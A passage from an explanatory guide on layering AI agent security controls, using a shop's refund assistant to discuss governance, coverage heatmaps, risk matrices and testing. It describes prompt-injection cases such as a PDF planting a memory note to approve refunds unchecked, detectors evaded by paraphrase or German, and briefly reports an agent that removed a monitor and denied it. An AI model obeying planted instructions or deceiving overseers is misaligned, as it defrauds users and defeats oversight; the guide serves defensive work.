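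Deciding how much to stop is harder. In the smart home where an assistant had read a corrupted schedule, Zhan and colleagues compared several responses to a late alert. Blocking every device command prevented the 13 remaining wrong lamp commands, but also blocked ten commands from an automation unrelated to the schedule. Stopping the affected team of agents left the automation running but shut down the assistant. Revoking only the assistant's permission to control the lamp let the assistant keep answering questions, but about 33 of its answers still relied on the corrupted schedule.

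The first preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alert, too soon for a person to read a message and respond. Cancelling queued actions would not have been enough either. In seven other test workloads, the agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came, and later steps issued the other 75.

For a loss that continues at a steady rate, the cost of delay is simple to calculate:

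loss = rate × (detection time + decision time + response time)

Suppose threat C diverts £100 an hour. If the daily reconciliation finds it after 24 hours and the shop takes two more hours to reach the technical lead and disable the tool, the shop loses £2,600. If software compared the payments with the bank's records every 15 minutes and the shop disabled the tool within half an hour of detection, it would lose at most £75. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a review that begins only after a session ends. Such a review can prevent a repetition but can't interrupt the session.

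A business that rents its model can't leave the response to flagged cases to the supplier. OpenAI monitors some outside use of Astra, but NDTV Profit reports that flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams, but must set this up themselves.

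## Governance: who owns the controls and who checks them

Because business customers have to set up their own alerts, somebody at the shop must know that the option exists, turn it on and decide who reads the alerts. A year later, somebody must check whether that person still reads them. This work is governance, and unlike the work of the other three layers, hardly any of it deals directly with a refund.

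### Is governance a layer?

There is a good case that governance isn't a layer of defence. A fraudster's emailed request can reach the payment service without passing through a director's quarterly review, so the review isn't a barrier between the fraudster and the money.

Counting governance as a layer can make a table of controls misleading. Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework, lists 24 controls in six groups. For 16 of them, Google names the risks each can address. The other eight make up the governance and assurance groups, which Google says apply to all risks. Seven of these are marked "All", and the eighth, policies and education for users, is marked "Will vary".

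Five of the specific controls address data poisoning, but only one addresses model evasion, in which someone alters an input so that the model misjudges it. Adding the seven universal controls brings the totals to 12 and 8, which makes model evasion look well protected, but even a risk with no specific controls would have a total of seven.

The same thing would happen in the shop's table of threats. If the governance cell were full in every row, every threat's depth would rise by one and the differences between threats would stay the same, so the column wouldn't help anyone decide whether B or E needs attention first. Every threat would also count as covered once the shop appointed a director, even those with no other controls.

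Google's assurance group also includes threat detection and incident response, which belong to monitoring in the refund assistant's scheme. Copying Google's rule would therefore fill the monitoring column too. Yet Google links agent observability, the logging on which such detection depends, to only two risks. The rule doesn't work in a table meant to reveal gaps, though it is reasonable for Google's purpose, which is to list practices that every organisation should have. A red team, for instance, can attack any part of a system.

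The case for calling governance a layer rests on what happens to other controls over time. Suppose the daily reconciliation catches 90% of diverted payments when the accountant does it. Suppose also that in any quarter there is a 10% chance that it quietly stops, because the accountant is busy or a data export breaks. (Both figures are invented.) Then:

share caught = share caught when the control runs × chance that it is running

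If nobody checks, the chance that the reconciliation is still running after two years is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the share caught falls to 39%. If the director checks every quarter and restarts whatever has stopped, the chance never falls below 90%, nor the share below 81%, so after two years the review roughly doubles the share caught. If the shop has no reconciliation, the review adds nothing, but a filled governance cell would hide that gap.

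Some governance bodies can also stop a harm directly. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose a Swiss-cheese defence for AI companies that use their most advanced models internally. Its layers include rules on who may use a model, a board and a team that oversee such use, and emergency plans made with governments. A board that can block a model's use can prevent harm as directly as a policy engine can. Stix and colleagues call their framework a first prototype and want each layer to address specific threats, which is a stricter test than Google's.

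To apply that test to each cell, the shop should fill in governance for a threat only if a reviewer does something that would stop or reveal it. The access review then counts as a control against a former supplier who misuses an old key, but not against any of threats A to E. If the director also searched each quarter's refunds for patterns across accounts, governance would count against E, though the search would reveal it only after much of the money had gone. The shop can record the rest of its governance separately by listing each control's owner, the date of its last test and the result.

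### The working parts

Most of the work consists of seven practices:

| Practice | What the shop does | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Lists every assistant with its tools and keys | The marketing team connects a second assistant to the payment service, and no control applies to it |
| Named owners | Gives each control one owner and a deputy | The reconciliation stops when the accountant is ill |
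| Access review | Checks each quarter which people and programs hold a key | A former supplier can still make payments |
| Change approval | Reviews new tools, model versions and instructions before use | A developer adds a store-credit tool that bypasses the policy engine |
| Testing | Attacks its own assistant | An update breaks the policy check and nobody notices |
| Incident procedure | Decides who may suspend refunds and whom they call | An employee sees the alarm but doesn't dare to stop the payments |
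| Audit | Has an outsider check the other six | Each owner is the only judge of his or her own work |

A control needs more than a named owner. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. IAPP would look for a named reviewer, the authority to decide, the event that makes the reviewer step in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For the weekly alert, the shop could write down that the accountant may suspend refunds without asking anyone, and must suspend them and then call the director if an alert is still unexplained after half an hour.

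Testing should cover people as well as software. The shop can send itself a complaint with hidden instructions and see whether the policy check refuses the payment. The director can also add a refund with no matching bank payment to the log, without warning the accountant, and measure how long it takes for someone to ask about it. This shows how quickly the shop's reconciliation detects a discrepancy in practice.

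An incident procedure needs a way for people to report incidents that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors. At the shop, whoever reads a customer's email about an unexpected refund needs to know where to forward the email.

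Sidhu and colleagues also find that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, although mature high-risk industries record them routinely. Suppose an employee notices hidden instructions on the approval screen and refuses the payment. The shop loses nothing, but unless she reports it, nobody learns that the attack got past the policy check. After a loss, investigators need the organisational record as well as the technical log to find out which safeguards the shop thought it had, who approved the latest change, and who had the authority to step in.

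The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), which accompany its AI Controls Matrix, call for an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, by assessors independent of the teams that build and run the system. Specific people or teams take responsibility for each finding, and a follow-up assessment confirms that the remedy works. Without the follow-up, an organisation can close a finding by rewriting a document. For a small shop, the assessor might be an outside accountant helped by a security tester, since few accountants can assess a policy engine.

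### Controls that fall between organisations

Suppose the shop had bought its assistant ready-made from a software company, which rents the model from an AI company. Each of the three can now assume that one of the others is looking after a control. Google's list is some help here, because it records who can implement each one:

| Control | Who can implement it, according to Google | For a bought assistant |
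|---|---|---|
| Removing poisoned training data | Model creators | AI company |
| Blocking hostile inputs | Model creators and model consumers | Any of the three |
| Agent permissions | Model consumers | Software company or shop |
| Agent observability | Model consumers | Software company or shop |
| Threat detection | Model creators and model consumers | Any of the three |

A company that can implement a control does not necessarily have a duty to do so. Google's list also puts the company that builds an application and the company that uses it in a single category, model consumers. All of the list's agent-specific controls belong to that category, so the AI company is not the obvious owner of any of them.

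The Cloud Security Alliance treats the application provider separately and makes it accountable for controls within its own infrastructure and the products it develops. That accountability doesn't cover the shop's own payment account. The software company may build a sound product and ask the shop for a payment key, and the shop may create one with no spending limit because the setup guide doesn't mention limits. The assistant could then empty the account even though both the company and the shop had done their part.

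Evidence can also be split between organisations. The daily reconciliation needs both the log of requests, which the software company has, and the bank statement, which the shop has. Sidhu and colleagues say that, more generally, signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, developers and partner companies, with no single actor seeing them all. The shop could get the log by requiring a daily export in its contract with the software company.

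The other parties may also be dishonest. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers four possible adversaries: the developer, the deployer or integrator, the end user, and anyone who retrains the model or builds software around it. One threat is a deployer that lies about which model it runs. If the software company quietly switched to a cheaper model, the shop's earlier tests would no longer apply to the assistant it was using.

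Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that 15 have a technical basis in commercial production today. But in these ratings, Ansari assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium capability. A customer who relies on a supplier's own logs also assumes that the supplier will cooperate.

### What the law requires, and from when

Two recent laws impose some of these practices, though neither covers every organisation that runs an agent.

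| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems | Human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems embedded in products | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, disclosure | Large frontier developers | A current disclosure statement filed with the state | 1 January 2027 |
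| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028 |

The EU's high-risk rules for stand-alone AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them by sixteen months, the National Law Review reports. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the later date for AI built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists, among the reasons for the postponement, delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national frameworks for governance and conformity assessment.

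According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, in its text of May 2026, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- give human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, pass information back for the provider's own monitoring after sale, under Article 72;
- tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use, if there is reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it;
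- inform the provider immediately of a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, to the extent that the deployer controls them.

These are monitoring and governance duties. Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to check each action against a policy before it takes effect. The condition on logs also matters for anyone who buys an assistant, because the software company may control most of the logs. IAPP adds that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

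The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened, such as a death or serious damage to property, but not near misses. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days otherwise.

An EU shop's refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since it doesn't decide who gets a job or a loan. The shop, like all deployers, would still have to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Before the amendment, deployers had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

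Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law regulating the companies that train the largest models when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the Illinois law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit rule applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A company that meets both thresholds later has 90 days before the rule applies to it.

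Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so the prospect of being hired again next year may influence the auditor's judgment.

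The audit mainly tests compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Because the developer writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, a company with weak rules can pass by following them. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, and a customer would learn more from such an assessment than from the audit.

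The Illinois law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues found in 2025 that governance of such use appeared to be absent. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days.

One kind of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that removed a monitor and denied it, as one of OpenAI's did, might therefore not count.

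A shop with a refund assistant falls outside most of this, so its governance depends largely on contracts and voluntary standards. The Cloud Security Alliance advises assessors to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. A shop could have all of these in order and still rely on a policy check that accepts forged returns policies. The Alliance's guidelines also call for adversarial testing where it applies, and the shop should ask its assessor for that as well as a document review.

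## How a coverage heatmap is built and read

Once every control has an owner, a coverage heatmap can help the shop's director see which threats the controls miss. Each row is a threat, each column is a layer, and the colour of a cell shows how much protection that layer gives against that threat.

Security teams know the format mainly from ATT&CK Navigator, a free web tool from MITRE. It displays ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems, with a column for each of the attacker's aims, such as getting in or stealing data. A team can give each technique a score, a colour and a comment, so that the ones it can't yet detect stand out. (Navigator calls each saved set of colours a "layer", which is unrelated to layers of defence.) ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is arranged the same way. As Chu points out, ATLAS describes what the attacker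 is doing, not where a defender could put a control. An organisation that wants to count layers of defence therefore has to supply its own columns.

### Six steps

1. Choose the threats, and record where the list came from. The source might be ATLAS, OWASP's list of risks, the organisation's own incidents, or a mixture.
2. Choose the layers, and define them so that each control belongs to only one layer for a given threat.
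3. Enter each control by name in every cell where it acts. "Monitoring" is too vague to check, whereas "daily reconciliation with the bank statement" can be checked.
4. Score each cell. The simplest score is yes or no. A finer one is the share of attempts that the control stops, with a note of whether the figure comes from a description or a trial.
5. Colour the cells by score, with separate colours for "no control", "nobody has checked" and "does not apply". If all three are blank, nobody can tell them apart.
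6. Read along the rows. A row shows everything that acts on one threat, and an empty row is a coverage gap. A column shows only how much work one layer does.

The first step limits which gaps the table can show. ATLAS lists what attackers do, so it has no entry for threat D, in which the assistant mixes up two customers called Martin. It probably doesn't list threat E, the stream of small refunds, either, because the fraudster never attacks the AI system. If the shop took its rows from ATLAS alone, it could miss two of its five threats and still have a table without gaps.

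### The refund assistant's table

The shop's table has three columns. It leaves out governance, which keeps the other controls working but does not itself act on any of the five threats.

| Threat | Provenance | Mediation | Monitoring | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Instructions hidden in an email | – | Policy check | Daily reconciliation | 2 |
| B. Forged policy in the knowledge base | Source labels | Policy check | Comparison of refunds with returned goods | 3 |
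| C. Refund tool that changes after approval | Signed, fixed versions | – | Daily reconciliation | 2 |
| D. Refund to the wrong customer | – | Policy check | Daily reconciliation | 2 |
| E. Stream of small refunds | – | – | Weekly alert | 1 |

Ten of the 15 cells are filled. In the provenance column, source labels let the shop's software reject a forged policy (B), and fixed versions let it block altered code (C). Nothing in the other three threats has a false origin. The email in A really comes from its sender, both Martins' orders are genuine, and the small claims in E come from real customer accounts.

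In the mediation column, the policy check can refuse a refund to a stranger's account (A), under a forged policy (B) or to the wrong customer (D), if it has independent information to check against. It can't stop C, where the payment goes wrong after a correct request, or E, where each claim follows the rules. Turning the weekly alert into an enforced limit would fill the cell for E.

Three controls fill the monitoring column. The daily reconciliation finds the mismatched entries in A, C and D, and the weekly alert acts on E. B needs a control beyond the shop's original seven, because a refund under a forged policy matches both an order and a payment. The accountant therefore compares refunds with the goods that customers returned.

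Some of these cells provide much less protection than others. Fixed versions don't help the shop against C because the payment company runs the refund tool. C would have a depth of one if we counted only the controls that work in the shop's set-up. E's one filled cell covers only a careless fraudster who makes all the claims from one account.

### Coverage, depth and weighted gaps

Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if at least one control in layer j acts on threat i, and 0 otherwise. With n threats:

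depth of threat i: dᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

coverage = (number of threats with dᵢ ≥ 1) / n

The shop's coverage is 5/5, or 100%, and its average depth is two. Neither figure shows how much money is at stake. For that, the shop can estimate a weighted gap for each threat:

gapᵢ = severityᵢ × likelihoodᵢ × (1 − protectionᵢ)

Severity is the loss from one incident if nothing prevents it, likelihood is the number of incidents to expect in a year, and protection is the share of the loss that the controls prevent. With yes-or-no cells, protection would be 1 for every covered threat and all five gaps would be zero, so the formula needs finer scores. The figures in this example are invented:

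| Threat | Loss per incident | Incidents a year | Share prevented | Remaining loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £400 | 20 | 95% | £400 |
| B | £6,000 | 0.5 | 80% | £600 |
| C | £50,000 | 0.1 | 70% | £1,500 |
| D | £40 | 30 | 80% | £240 |
| E | £18,000 | 0.5 | 30% | £6,300 |

E accounts for about 70% of the remaining loss. A, C and D all have a depth of two, yet the gap for C is more than six times the gap for D. Depth alone would have treated them as equals. (Whether two filled cells protect twice as well as one is a separate question, which depends on whether they fail together.)

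The result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If a fraud like E happens once in ten years instead of once in two, its gap falls to £1,260 and C becomes the most expensive threat. Before spending money on the top row, the director should check whether it stays on top under other plausible guesses. Chu expects a rational attacker to choose whichever layer has no control, so closing one gap may also make other threats more likely.

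### Chu's 28 cells

Chu's survey uses the same kind of table for research on agent security. Its rows are the seven layers of an agent, from the foundation model to governance. Its columns show when the harm occurs after an attack is planted: within the same model call, later in the same session, in a later session, or at no fixed time. The last column covers slow drift in the agent's behaviour and backdoors that stay inactive until triggered.

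One of Chu's constructed cases shows why time matters. A customer asks a support agent about a missing refund and attaches a PDF. The PDF contains an instruction in tiny text for the agent to remember to approve this user's refunds above $500 without checking. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent finds the note in its memory and pays a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Each session looks routine in the log, so a detector that examines one session at a time has nothing to flag.

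Chu lists 15 kinds of defence, with the layers and time spans that each is meant to cover. Entering all 15 in the grid gives these counts:

| Layer | Same call | Same session | Later session | No fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool execution | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ecosystem | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
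| Governance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Seven cells are empty, which matches Chu's figure, and six more have only one kind of defence. Most of the empty cells are on the right, where the harm comes late. The refund tool of threat C could go on either side of the table. Chu places compromises like the Postmark incident in the same-session cell of the ecosystem layer, where two defences apply. Code that lies dormant until triggered fits better in the last column of that row, where no defences apply.

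These counts record claimed coverage, meaning that a defence is described as applying to a cell. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, are claimed to cover eight of the 28 cells. Chu warns that in practice they come closer to covering only the first column, because they can't explain a long series of steps. Counting them only in that column raises the number of empty cells from seven to eight and the number of cells with a single defence from six to nine.

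Chu also says that three of the seven empty cells contain documented attacks, but the survey's own count of papers suggests that this is too low. Chu's three cells don't include the foundation layer with no fixed time, where the survey counts six papers. Chu attributes that cell's recent growth to work on model backdoors, including BackdoorLLM (a benchmark of eight ways to plant one) and NeuroStrike (an attack on individual neurons). At least four empty cells therefore have documented attacks. Two other empty cells in the foundation row have nine and four papers, but these counts mix attacks with defences and tests, so they don't show whether those cells contain documented attacks too.

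The same cell also shows how much a gap can depend on the way defences are assigned to layers. For dormant backdoors, Chu recommends checking where a model came from and examining its weights, and assigns this advice to the foundation and cognitive layers together. The list of 15 defences puts interpretability tools under the cognitive and governance layers only, so the foundation cell stays empty. The governance row has the opposite mistake, since the grid counts two defences in its last cell but Chu's table of research gaps shows none there.

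Chu systematically searched four databases and found 1,634 records published between January 2021 and April 2026. Chu kept 116 papers and placed them in the grid 144 times, since a paper could belong in more than one cell. Chu coded the papers alone, with no second person to repeat the work, and does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than plus or minus one. If the table of defences has a similar margin of error, any of its six cells with only one kind of defence could actually be empty.

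The search also largely left out hacker conference talks, suppliers' security notices and red-team reports, so a cell may be empty even though a working commercial product exists. A filled cell may contain a defence that few organisations use. Chu cites AgentIndex, a benchmark of how organisations govern their agents, in which fewer than 20% of the enterprise deployments surveyed had any monitoring across sessions.

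Chu publishes a second heatmap with the same rows and columns, whose colours show how many papers study each cell. A dark cell means researchers have studied the threat well, not that anyone can stop it. The six cells in the lower right, where the last three layers meet the last two time spans, make up 21% of the grid but hold only 6.3% of the assignments. Chu says these cells contain the most severe threats, but the map can't confirm that because it only counts papers.

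### Forty-nine attacks and thirteen products

A company choosing what to buy needs a table of products. Rostamzadeh and colleagues marked which of 13 products for securing MCP systems cover each of 49 attacks. In their measure, called capability-based coverage, a product gets a mark if it can "reasonably detect, block, or constrain" an attack under common assumptions about the attacker and the set-up. The mark means the product is in the right place to act and has a suitable method, so a scanner that missed half of all poisoned tools would get the same mark as one that missed none.

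At least nine of the 49 attacks have no mark from any product. They include goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes the agent's understanding of its whole task, and resource overload, in which the agent makes so many expensive tool calls that the system slows down or stops. The contrast between tool poisoning and attacks on the connection between systems is just as sharp:

| Attack | What happens | Products that cover it, out of 13 |
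|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description contains hidden instructions | 11 |
| Collusion between agents | Agents coordinate in harmful ways | 2 |
| Man in the middle | Someone intercepts or alters messages between client and server | 1 |
| Rebinding | A trusted server's name leads to an attacker's server | 1 |
| Poisoned communication between agents | False messages travel from one agent to another | 0 |

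Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers often put defences where tools are easiest to inspect. This is plausible for tool poisoning, because a scanner can read a tool's description before anyone uses the tool. An organisation will buy only one or two of the eleven products marked, and several of the eleven are scanners that read the same description at the same moment, so eleven marks don't mean eleven layers of defence.

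The transport rows may also make the gap look wider than it is, because the table includes only defences designed for MCP. Ordinary web encryption has no column, even though it already makes it hard to intercept messages between the shop and the payment company. In its own table, the shop should list every control it has, including ones older than AI.

The paper's two summaries of the same products are also inconsistent. One gives percentages by layer and lists ToolHive, a product for managing MCP servers, as covering 100% of the attacks on registries and the supply chain. The attack-by-attack table has no mark for ToolHive against any of them. A buyer who looked only at the percentages would have chosen ToolHive to cover those attacks.

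### What a filled cell can hide

A coverage label can group very different situations, even when a supplier inspects its own code closely. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications — Coverage Mapping* (2026) checks version 1.1.0 of the company's toolkit for controlling agents against ten risks. It is a self-assessment, though it rests on two independent scans of the code and attempts to bypass each claimed protection. The toolkit fully mitigated none of the risks and partly covered nine. The tenth, model theft, was out of scope because the toolkit doesn't host models.

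"Partly covered" includes both controls that work and controls that nobody has connected. For six of the ten risks, Microsoft found detection software that the toolkit's usual path for running agents did not use to block anything. The prompt injection detector could scan text, but none of the software linking the toolkit to an agent called it. Another component tracked how much text an agent processed and issued warnings, but never stopped an agent that passed the limit. A heatmap built from the list of components would show these cells as filled. One way of connecting agents did enforce some of the protections, so a cell's correct colour could depend on which connection an organisation used.

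The prompt injection detector was also narrow. It recognised known English phrases and some encoded text, but not paraphrases or other languages, and it didn't scan what tools sent back. Switching it on would give a shop some protection against threat A, but the attacker could get round it by writing in German.

Sometimes the control in a cell addresses a related threat instead of the one listed. Microsoft rates training data poisoning as partly covered because the toolkit can check what an agent writes to its memory. That check could help with a forged policy or a planted note, but not with poisoned training data, which Microsoft places outside the toolkit's scope. Anyone who read only the row's name and colour would wrongly conclude that the toolkit gives some protection against training data poisoning.

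Colours can also represent something other than protection. Immersive, a cybersecurity training company, has a heatmap of ATLAS techniques whose colours show how much training staff have completed. This is useful to a training manager, but if every employee at the shop took a course on prompt injection, the row for A would turn green even though the policy check was still switched off.

Many heatmaps rest on expert opinion. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, rates how much protection each countermeasure gives against threats to MCP and to a protocol for messages between agents. Goujon labels the ratings as expert judgement and states that none of the book's own figures comes from a documented pilot. Every judged cell in a heatmap should have a similar label. When two experts disagree, the cautious choice is to colour the cell by the lower rating until a test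 settles the question. If one thinks the weekly alert would stop 60% of losses from E and the other thinks 20%, the shop should plan for 20% rather than the 40% average, which neither expert believes.

### Rows, averages and risk matrices

The choice of rows can change the coverage figure without changing the protection. Suppose the shop had no weekly alert, leaving E uncovered and coverage at four threats out of five, or 80%. Splitting A into five rows (white text, plain text, attachments, forwarded emails and messages in other languages) and marking the policy check in each would raise coverage to eight out of nine, or 89%, without adding a control.

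The shop should split a row when a control acts on one version of a threat but not another. One row is enough if the same controls act equally well on both versions. For C, separate rows for a refund tool that the shop runs and one that the payment company runs would reveal a weakness that a single row hides.

Lists from outside the organisation change too. Microsoft's mapping uses the ten categories of OWASP's 2023 list. The 2025 edition adds categories for leaked system prompts and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical forms in which many systems store documents for retrieval. A knowledge base like the shop's may rely on vectors and embeddings. An organisation that compares this year's percentage with last year's should check that the rows are still the same.

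Averages hide the rows that matter most. The shop's ten filled cells give an average depth of two. A table in which A, B and C had three layers each, D had one and E had none would have the same average. Both tables are 67% full, but the second leaves E uncovered. A report to the director should therefore list the weakest rows first, and give the average afterwards if at all.

Risk matrices, which many organisations use to decide which gaps to close, have a related problem. A risk matrix is a grid that sorts threats into a few bands of likelihood and severity and colours each combination. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes rates the smaller risk higher. Typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

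The shop can reproduce both faults with a grid of four squares. It counts a threat as frequent if it happens at least once a year, and as severe if it costs at least £1,000 each time. The square for threats that are both frequent and severe is red, the two squares for threats that are only one of these are amber, and the square for threats that are neither is green.

| Threat | Incidents a year | Loss per incident | Expected loss a year | Colour |
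|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diversion of payments | 0.9 | £50,000 | £45,000 | Amber |
| Wrong customer | 30 | £40 | £1,200 | Amber |
| A small fraud | 1.1 | £1,100 | £1,210 | Red |

The first two threats share a colour although one costs nearly forty times as much as the other. The small fraud gets the most urgent colour but costs far less than the diverted payments. Cox found that when frequent threats tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random decisions. The refund assistant's threats follow this pattern, with many cheap mix-ups and few expensive diversions.

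Coverage heatmaps can lose information in the same way as scores that multiply likelihood by severity. If the shop scores each cell from 0 to 3 and adds up the row, three weak controls scoring 1 each get the same total as one excellent control scoring 3. The scores only rank the controls, and adding them assumes that the steps between scores are equal. The shop can keep colours for a quick overview if it also records the estimates behind them, such as the share of attempts stopped or the money still at risk.

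### Filling cells by test

The most reliable way to fill a cell is to attack the control and count what gets through. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) used this method to compare eight families of defence against false statements planted in an AI system's conversations, in 3,249 sessions with three families of models. Its rows show whether the attacker puts the false statement in the stored history, in material such as a retrieved document, or in the current instructions.

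A hash check on the stored history detected all 126 alterations for each model, with no false alarms, so its cell for that threat should be dark. The check doesn't act on false documents or instructions, because neither changes the history. Another control compares a document's recorded source with a list of expected sources. It can catch a document whose source record is missing or forged, but not a false document from an expected source that an attacker has taken over. In the shop, this control could stop a stranger's forged returns policy but miss one added through the returns manager's own account.

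Giovanny and colleagues also counted harmless sessions that the defences flagged, and this changes the ranking. Classic defences based on text patterns flagged 35% to 50% of them. A crude rule of refusing suspicious requests cut the rate at which models accepted planted statements to 2.4%, but ruined 33% to 100% of legitimate exchanges. A heatmap coloured only by attacks stopped would make this rule look excellent. A better design accepted instructions only through a channel whose source it had verified, which kept the acceptance rate at or below 1.2% and raised no false alarms.

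Tested coverage still applies only to the attacks in the test. In an exploratory part of the study, some defences stopped every instruction worded like a typical override. When the researchers reworded the instructions to remove the telltale features, 47.7% to 49.5% succeeded, about as many as without the defence. None of the checks flagged a false statement that the researchers had split into several harmless-looking pieces. A heatmap with a single row for planted statements would have shown a good average and hidden both failures.

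The number of attempts matters as well. If the shop tries n attacks and its control stops them all, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a control blocks all 20 test attempts, it could still let through about 14% of attacks. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all blocked. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would send. If the control is a fixed rule, 20 copies of the same email count as one attempt, because the rule treats them all alike.

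Chu recommends testing each defence twice, once against a fixed set of attacks and once against an attacker who can observe the defence and adapt, and publishing the false alarms along with the successes. For threats that work across sessions, at least five changes of session should separate planting the attack from trying to exploit it. None of the ten security benchmarks in Chu's survey goes beyond a single session, so none can show whether the eight filled cells in the last two columns of Chu's grid are justified.

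The shop can test most of its own cells within a few days. It can send itself hidden instructions, add a forged policy to a copy of the knowledge base, write in from two accounts with the same surname, and make a series of small claims from several addresses. In each filled cell, the shop then records the result, the date, and the versions of the model and the control it tested, because an update to either can make the result obsolete. Threat C is harder to test, since the shop can't alter the code on the payment company's server. But it can ask the company to send one agreed test refund to the wrong account and see whether the reconciliation finds it.

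## When several layers protect better than one

Threat A, the instructions hidden in an email, has a depth of two in the shop's table because both the policy check and the daily reconciliation act on it. What the second layer adds depends on how often it catches the attacks that the first one misses. The usual argument for layers runs like this:

1. Each layer misses only some attacks.
2. The layers miss attacks independently, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more and no less likely.
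3. The share of attacks that get past every layer is therefore the product of the separate miss rates.

Multiplying the miss rates of several layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. If they did, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and six such layers would let through one attack in a million. The shop could then get excellent protection from mediocre controls by buying enough of them.

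Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the calculation to an insurer's assistant, using illustrative figures. They add one layer at a time and multiply the miss rates:

| Attack | Model's own refusals | Plus input filter | Plus output filter | Plus access control on documents | Plus separate model for outside text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
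| Hostile instructions typed by the user | 40% | 12% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Hostile instructions in a retrieved document | 80% | 76% | 42% | 42% | 4.2% |
| Retrieving a file the user may not see | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |

The first premise doesn't always hold. If a layer can't detect a type of attack, its miss rate for that attack is 100%, so it doesn't lower the combined miss rate. For example, the input filter checks what the user types, so it does little about hostile text in a document. The shop therefore needs a separate miss rate for each threat. It also needs every attack to go through every layer, so no tool may bypass the policy engine.

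The second premise, independence, fails more often, and the failure is harder to notice.

### Easy attacks and hard ones

Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and each of two layers misses 2% of those. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the attackers write better, and each layer misses 82% of them. Each layer still misses 10% overall:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

But the two together miss far more than 1%:

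0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 0.068, or 6.8%

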